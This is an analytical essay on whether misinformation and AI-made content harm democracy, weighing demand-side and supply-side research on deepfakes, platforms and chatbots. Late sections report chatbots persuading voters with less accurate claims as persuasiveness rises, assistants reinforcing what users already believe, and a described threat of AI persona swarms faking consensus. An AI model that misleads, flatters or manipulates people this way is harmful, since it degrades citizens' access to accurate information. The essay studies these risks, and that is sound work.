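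Both camps cite research by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues on politicians who dismiss true stories as fake. Simon and Altay call the evidence of an effect limited. Petersen and Bechmann stress that the tactic can work unless clear documentation shows what happened. That exception matters because video used to be clear documentation, and better deepfakes make it less so. Thousands of witnesses could vouch for Harris, but a politician whom one person secretly films in a private room can deny the recording much more easily.

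Ordinary users make such accusations too. During the 2024 European election, Digitaliseringsministeriet found 178 cases in which Danes accused other profiles of being fake. One user called the candidate Stine Bosse a deepfake as an insult rather than out of sincere doubt, writing that no real person could be so stupid.

Petersen and Bechmann worry more about people losing trust in information as a whole than about people believing particular false stories. They think false stories confuse most people rather than persuade them. Confused citizens know less about how to pursue their own interests and have fewer shared facts to argue from. AI could therefore do damage even if it never changed anyone's opinion of a party and people read no more false stories than before.

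The evidence for this is still limited. Simon and Altay describe a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake made people find all kinds of media less credible, even after they had learned it was fake. But participants saw only one short clip, and nobody tested them again. Simon and Altay think people may instead rely more on sources they already trust. That would protect established newspapers, but it would do little for people who trust none of them, who are also the most likely to seek out misinformation.

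### Caution or conflict

The two camps share much of their evidence. Petersen and Bechmann cite Altay and Mercier, and Simon and Altay cite Petersen's work on the need for chaos. Both camps hold that most people are hard to persuade and that a small minority seeks out most of the misinformation.

Mercier stresses what he calls open vigilance. People compare a claim with what they already know, weigh the arguments and consider the source, so they reject most attempts to mislead them. Petersen stresses conflict and frustration, which lead some people to share a story because it is useful, whether or not it would pass such checks. Vigilance explains why large numbers of AI-made stories would leave most people's views unchanged. It is less reassuring about the few who want stories to use against others, because AI is a convenient tool for them even if they already had enough such stories.

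Vigilance can also make people doubt true news. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. They offer this as evidence that people are not gullible, but it also fits the worry that AI will make people doubt things that are true.

The camps also interpret the low figures for misinformation differently. Altay and colleagues argue that misinformation gets too much attention, given how little of it people see. Petersen and Bechmann reply that the measured share is only a small part of the total, because fact-checkers have time to examine only some of what circulates. They conclude that low percentages cannot show the problem to be small, though they do not claim that it is large.

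The inference from demand to "AI will change little" is therefore Simon, Altay and Mercier's, and the book does not justify attributing it to Petersen. Petersen also wrote the book's passages on AI with Bechmann, who has studied AI-made images herself, so they do not show what he alone thinks. Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics*, written before the 2024 elections, took a position close to the book's, that many of the fears were overblown but AI could still do real harm by changing how misinformation is made and spread.

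On policy, the difference is mostly one of emphasis. Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that AI needs some regulation and support ways of tracing where content came from. Simon and Altay warn that sweeping rules could restrict legitimate speech, and that alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy. A Danish experiment that Petersen and Bechmann describe only partly supports the second warning. Alarming language about misinformation made Danes more worried but also increased their support for democracy, perhaps because they trust their institutions more than people elsewhere do.

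Petersen and Bechmann propose tighter platform regulation, labels on AI-made content, and public registers where citizens could look up whether a picture or video is synthetic. They accept that the registers would not stop deliberate disinformation, since a propagandist has no reason to register a fake. But the registers would reduce the everyday doubt that unlabelled AI content creates. The risk is that once honest users label their AI pictures, a fake without a label will look more genuine than it does now.

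## What are the strongest objections, and how far can they be answered?

Critics of the demand-side view mostly argue against the view in general, or against Altay and Mercier, rather than against Petersen. Petersen and Bechmann already concede part of what these critics say, but some of the objections also apply to their book.

### What the counts leave out

The demand-side view rests partly on low counts of misinformation, which depend heavily on what researchers count. Petersen and Bechmann list six studies whose estimates are percentages of different things, from 0.06% of what Danes saw in their Facebook feeds to 7% of the links that American Facebook users clicked. The counts also depend on how researchers filter their data. In a study of English-language tweets from March 2020, the share of misinformation fell from 3.95% to 0.57% after further filtering.

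The choice of denominator can change a percentage even more. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reports that untrustworthy sites received 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Researchers who also counted television put fake news sites at 0.1% of the American media diet. Both figures are low, but the first is nearly sixty times the second.

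Most of these researchers label whole websites rather than read each story, so they count true stories on unreliable sites as misinformation and miss false stories on reliable ones. Petersen and Bechmann call the measured share the tip of the iceberg. They point out that Italy, Lithuania, Greece and France seem to invest more in fact-checking than the Nordic countries do, which makes misinformation easier to find in those four countries. Denmark's low figures may partly reflect less fact-checking.

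Other falsehoods hardly enter the counts. Researchers cannot access encrypted chat groups, and platforms give smaller languages little attention. By 2021 Facebook offered its service in 110 languages but had people reviewing content in only 70. Budak and colleagues expect people outside the United States and Western Europe to see more false content for such reasons.

In *Thinking Clearly About Misinformation*, Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues add that people can mislead by choosing true facts selectively, or "paltering". They also compare a false narrative to a river with many tributaries. Someone may pick up its gist from a friend or a news report without visiting the site where it began, so a count of visits to that site would miss them.

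The best evidence that such omissions matter comes from Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. To estimate how much Facebook content had contributed to low uptake of the COVID-19 vaccine in the United States, they first ran experiments with 18,725 people to measure how vaccine stories changed intentions to get vaccinated. They then used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook, and combined each prediction with the number of people who had seen the link.

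Unflagged content that encouraged scepticism did 46 times as much damage in total as the falsehoods that fact-checkers had flagged, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*. A typical unflagged story was less persuasive but reached far more people, as MIT Sloan (2024) explained. For example, if a flagged falsehood put off five times the share of its readers that an unflagged story did, but unflagged stories got 230 times as many views, the unflagged stories would do 46 times as much damage in total (230 divided by five).

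Many of the unflagged stories were accurate reports of rare deaths after vaccination. Two of the researchers, Jennifer Allen and David Rand, note in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* that much of this coverage came from reputable outlets such as the *Chicago Tribune*. Readers did not need a grievance to come across it. Editors chose the headlines and Facebook distributed the stories, which is a supply-side explanation of a large effect.

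The study estimated intentions, which people do not always act on. It also concerned a new vaccine, about which many people were still undecided, so it is weaker evidence about party politics. Still, it is a serious objection to inferring from low counts of fake news that misleading content does little harm.

This objection weakens Petersen's account of motives less than it weakens the low counts of false news. Hostile partisans in the Twitter study shared more mainstream news as well as more false news, so hostile people may have helped spread the vaccine stories too. But if accurate stories with misleading headlines cause most of the harm, the relevant audience is much larger than the one per cent of users who post most links to false-news sites.

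Allen and Rand suggest that misinformation could be defined more widely, as anything that leads people to be misinformed. The drawback is that misinformation then causes false beliefs by definition, which settles the dispute with the demand side without any data. They accept that people will almost never agree fully on what counts, and propose that researchers test experimentally which content misleads. Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024), in *Misinformed about misinformation*, trace many of the field's contradictory findings to differences in definition. The two positions are compatible, and Duncan Watts co-wrote both the vaccine study and the article by Budak and colleagues.

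### A symptom that makes the disease worse

In June 2024 *Nature* published two opposing articles in the same issue. Budak and colleagues argued that public debate overstates how much misinformation people see, how far algorithms are to blame and how much harm social media causes. Ecker, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation poses a bigger threat to democracy than you might think*, called the fight against misinformation "valid, warranted and urgently required".

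Budak and colleagues consider audience demand the most important factor in exposure to false and extremist content. On YouTube, only 0.4% of the algorithm's recommendations led to videos from extremist channels. People who watched such videos had often expressed racial resentment and hostile sexism beforehand, and many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. After the storming of the Capitol, technology companies cut off Parler, a far-right social network. Its users moved to similar sites, and total consumption of fringe content did not noticeably change.

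They also describe a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which researchers replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with posts in reverse chronological order. After three months, the change had no measurable effect on a range of political attitudes. The algorithm had been showing people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed did, but more from sources that shared their politics.

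Earlier efforts on the supply side may partly explain these results. Budak and colleagues acknowledge that the problems may have been worse before Facebook changed its practices after the 2016 election and YouTube did so in 2019. The YouTube figure comes from 2020, so it may reflect an algorithm that the company had already improved. In January 2025, however, Meta announced that it would stop using certified fact-checkers in the United States. A platform with fewer controls could give different results.

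The argument continued in the journal *American Psychologist*. In *Why misinformation must not be ignored* (2025), Ecker and colleagues argued that misinformation is fairly common under a reasonably broad definition, and that it changes important beliefs and behavior. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, replied that it shapes the form of people's false beliefs but doesn't necessarily cause their behavior. For example, a parent who refuses a vaccine may say that it causes autism. If the parent had never heard that claim, Altay and Mercier would expect them to refuse anyway out of distrust and give another reason.

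Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) answered in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that the effects run both ways. In an earlier article, Tay and Lewandowsky's group had argued that if misinformation were merely a symptom, nothing would change if all of it disappeared, which they found implausible. This test is too easy to answer Altay and Mercier, who already accept that people's beliefs would take a different form. It is harder to establish whether people would behave differently.

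On that question, Tay and Lewandowsky's group cite a study of American cable television. A channel's position in the line-up affects how much people watch it, and varies between places more or less at random. Researchers could therefore compare places where people saw more of an unreliable news source with places where they saw less, for reasons unrelated to what they wanted. Exposure to such sources reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is better evidence than any survey against the view that misinformation is purely a symptom of demand, because supply varied while demand, on average, did not. But the study concerns hours of television rather than a single post, so it is compatible with Petersen and Bechmann's view that single items do little while repeated exposure may do more.

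Distrust can itself result from what people see. In an essay in *The New Yorker*, the anthropologist Manvir Singh blamed paranoid falsehoods more on a crisis of trust than on bots and algorithms. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied in *The Facts on Misinformation* (2024) that bots and recommendation algorithms spread falsehoods that contribute to that crisis. The center offered little new evidence, and it agreed that most causes of political polarization are older than social media, but its logical point is sound.

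Suppose job losses and a corruption scandal make 100 people in a town so distrustful that they seek out false stories. The stories they share make another 20 people equally distrustful. Those 20 share stories that bring in four more, and so on, until the total approaches 125. If each group instead recruited half its own number, the total would approach 200. Removing the false stories would reduce the total to 100 in either case, while removing the original causes would reduce it to zero.

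In the first town, "symptom" fairly describes most of the problem. In the second, the job losses and the scandal started everything, but the word is misleading because half of the distrust would disappear along with the stories. How well the word fits depends on how strong the loop is, and the loop can be fairly strong even if each story persuades few people.

Piccardi and colleagues measured part of such a loop in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 American presidential campaign. As each person's feed loaded, their software used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts down for some users and up for others. On a scale from 0 to 100, users' feelings towards the other party changed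 by more than two points, becoming warmer when they saw fewer such posts and colder when they saw more.

This matters for Petersen's argument because he treats dislike of the other party as a main cause of sharing. If a feed can change that dislike in ten days, a platform helps create the demand it serves. The result does not contradict the earlier Facebook experiment, because a chronological feed does not single out hostile posts and can contain many of them.

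However, two points on a scale of 100 is a small change, and the researchers moved hostile posts rather than false ones. They also did not show that warmer feelings led people to share less misinformation, and the earlier experiment by Calianos, Byles and colleagues suggests that warmer feelings may not have that effect. So there is good evidence that hostile posts affect people's feelings, but much weaker evidence for the other half of the loop, in which those feelings affect how much misinformation people share.

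Defenders of the demand-side view can also cite Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation during the pandemic. *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023) compared trends before and after the policy. Facebook removed some antivaccine and some provaccine content, but overall engagement with antivaccine content did not fall. The antivaccine content that remained became more misleading and more politically polarized. People who wanted the material evidently kept finding it. But a platform's design can help them find it, so the study poorly supports the idea that platforms do not matter.

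Petersen and Bechmann are less vulnerable to this objection than Altay and Mercier. Their account of distrust allows for misinformation to deepen it, and they report that the spread of digital platforms has had a small polarizing effect on societies. In the Reuters Institute's *Are fears about online misinformation in the US election overblown?*, Altay says that platforms "make some things visible that were not visible before". Petersen and Bechmann largely agree, but add that angry people used to have more trouble finding one another. People who find allies online can do things they could not do alone, even if no one has changed their mind.

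### Conversation as a means of persuasion

Petersen and Bechmann's doubts about persuasion rest largely on research into advertisements, campaign visits and posts. But a chatbot can answer each objection as a person raises it. Experiments published in *Nature* and *Science* in December 2025 tested whether this makes a difference. According to VCU News' *Here are five primary dangers from political AI chatbots*, the experiments in both journals showed that chatbots could change people's political views, though not always with accurate facts.

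In the *Nature* paper, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned participants in the United States, Canada and Poland to talk with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. Among 2,306 Americans, a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. Video advertisements usually have smaller effects.

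*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, reports three larger experiments in which a total of 76,977 British participants discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and around 40% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to the individual mattered less, as Simon and Altay would have expected.

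The most effective technique was to supply a great deal of information. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that accuracy fell where persuasiveness rose. This does not prove that the false claims persuaded people, because a model that makes more claims may run out of reliable ones. But a campaign that trains a chatbot only to win votes could misinform people without intending to.

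These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that it is "practically impossible" to move people who are not already disposed to move, because many participants began on the other side and still shifted. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and the effects may be larger with current models, which are more capable.

The best reply is that the researchers paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, a Trump supporter has little reason to spend ten minutes with a chatbot that praises Harris, and given selective exposure, most probably would not. Even in an experiment, an attitude can move several points without changing a vote. In a real campaign, opponents would use chatbots too. Kalla and Broockman found that ordinary campaigning had no effect in general elections, which shows how large the gap can be between a persuasive argument and an election result.

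That reply works well against a chatbot on a party's website. It works less well against an assistant that people already use for recipes and homework, because they may also ask it about politics in passing. Whoever controls or manipulates such an assistant does not need to recruit an audience. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, worries that even its references may mislead. He told VCU News about a study in which roughly 50% to 90% of language models' answers to medical questions were not fully supported by the sources they cited.

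Arnold's most pressing concern, however, is that chatbots reinforce what their users already believe. This concern fits Petersen's view better than it fits the persuasion experiments. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, companies have a reason to supply one, and AI would then strengthen existing divisions more than it changed people's minds.

An operator using coordinated AI personas would not have to recruit anyone. Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026) that one operator could run many artificial accounts that keep consistent identities, remember earlier conversations, adapt to how people respond and join existing online communities. Together, these accounts could make a fringe opinion look common. The article describes what the technology makes possible and does not measure its effect on voters.

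Marie and Petersen's research on like-minded audiences suggests why the danger may be real. Artificial accounts could convince real users that their audience agrees with them, and those users might then share stories they would otherwise have kept to themselves. On the demand-side view, the personas would still succeed mainly where they build on an existing conflict, as Petersen and Bechmann say of bots and foreign propagandists. But latent demand becomes more harmful when a fake crowd encourages people to act on it.

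### Could any finding count against it?

A careless version of the demand-side view can explain any outcome, because the only evidence of whether people wanted a false story is whether it spread. Petersen's studies avoid this circularity when they measure hostility or the need for chaos separately from sharing. The problem returns when motives are described as the motor and platforms as accelerators, since evidence of strong platform effects can always count as evidence for the accelerators. To be testable, the view has to claim that motives explain more of the spread than supply and distribution do.

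That claim would be weaker if hostility no longer predicted who shares false stories once researchers accounted for what each person's feed contained. It would also be weaker if a platform made false stories much less visible and their total consumption fell, with no matching rise elsewhere. The experience with Parler and with Facebook's vaccine policy suggests otherwise, but both cases concern determined minorities. The claim would be weaker still if trusting people with little interest in politics began to seek out and share false stories after researchers, or a change in an algorithm, had exposed them to such material. For AI in particular, the evidence against the view would be strong if consumption of false stories rose sharply where cheap AI content arrived but distrust and polarization had not changed beforehand.

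The objection that Petersen's view excuses platforms is more about politics than evidence. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights remarked that Mark Zuckerberg would applaud the idea that society should cure its own divisions rather than examine how platforms have worsened them. Companies can use the argument this way. Facebook has also funded some research by Petersen and Bor, which is a reason to check it carefully but does not make the findings wrong.

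Demand for misinformation also doesn't excuse the companies that supply it. Petersen and Bechmann compare the case for regulating platforms with earlier regulation of the tobacco and pharmaceutical industries. Governments restrict how companies sell cigarettes even though smokers want them. Budak and colleagues want to hold platforms accountable for the small groups that consume the most false and extreme content, including for the tools that let producers of that content gain subscribers and earn money from them. If demand is as concentrated as they believe, platforms have less excuse for not monitoring these groups, because there are fewer accounts to watch.
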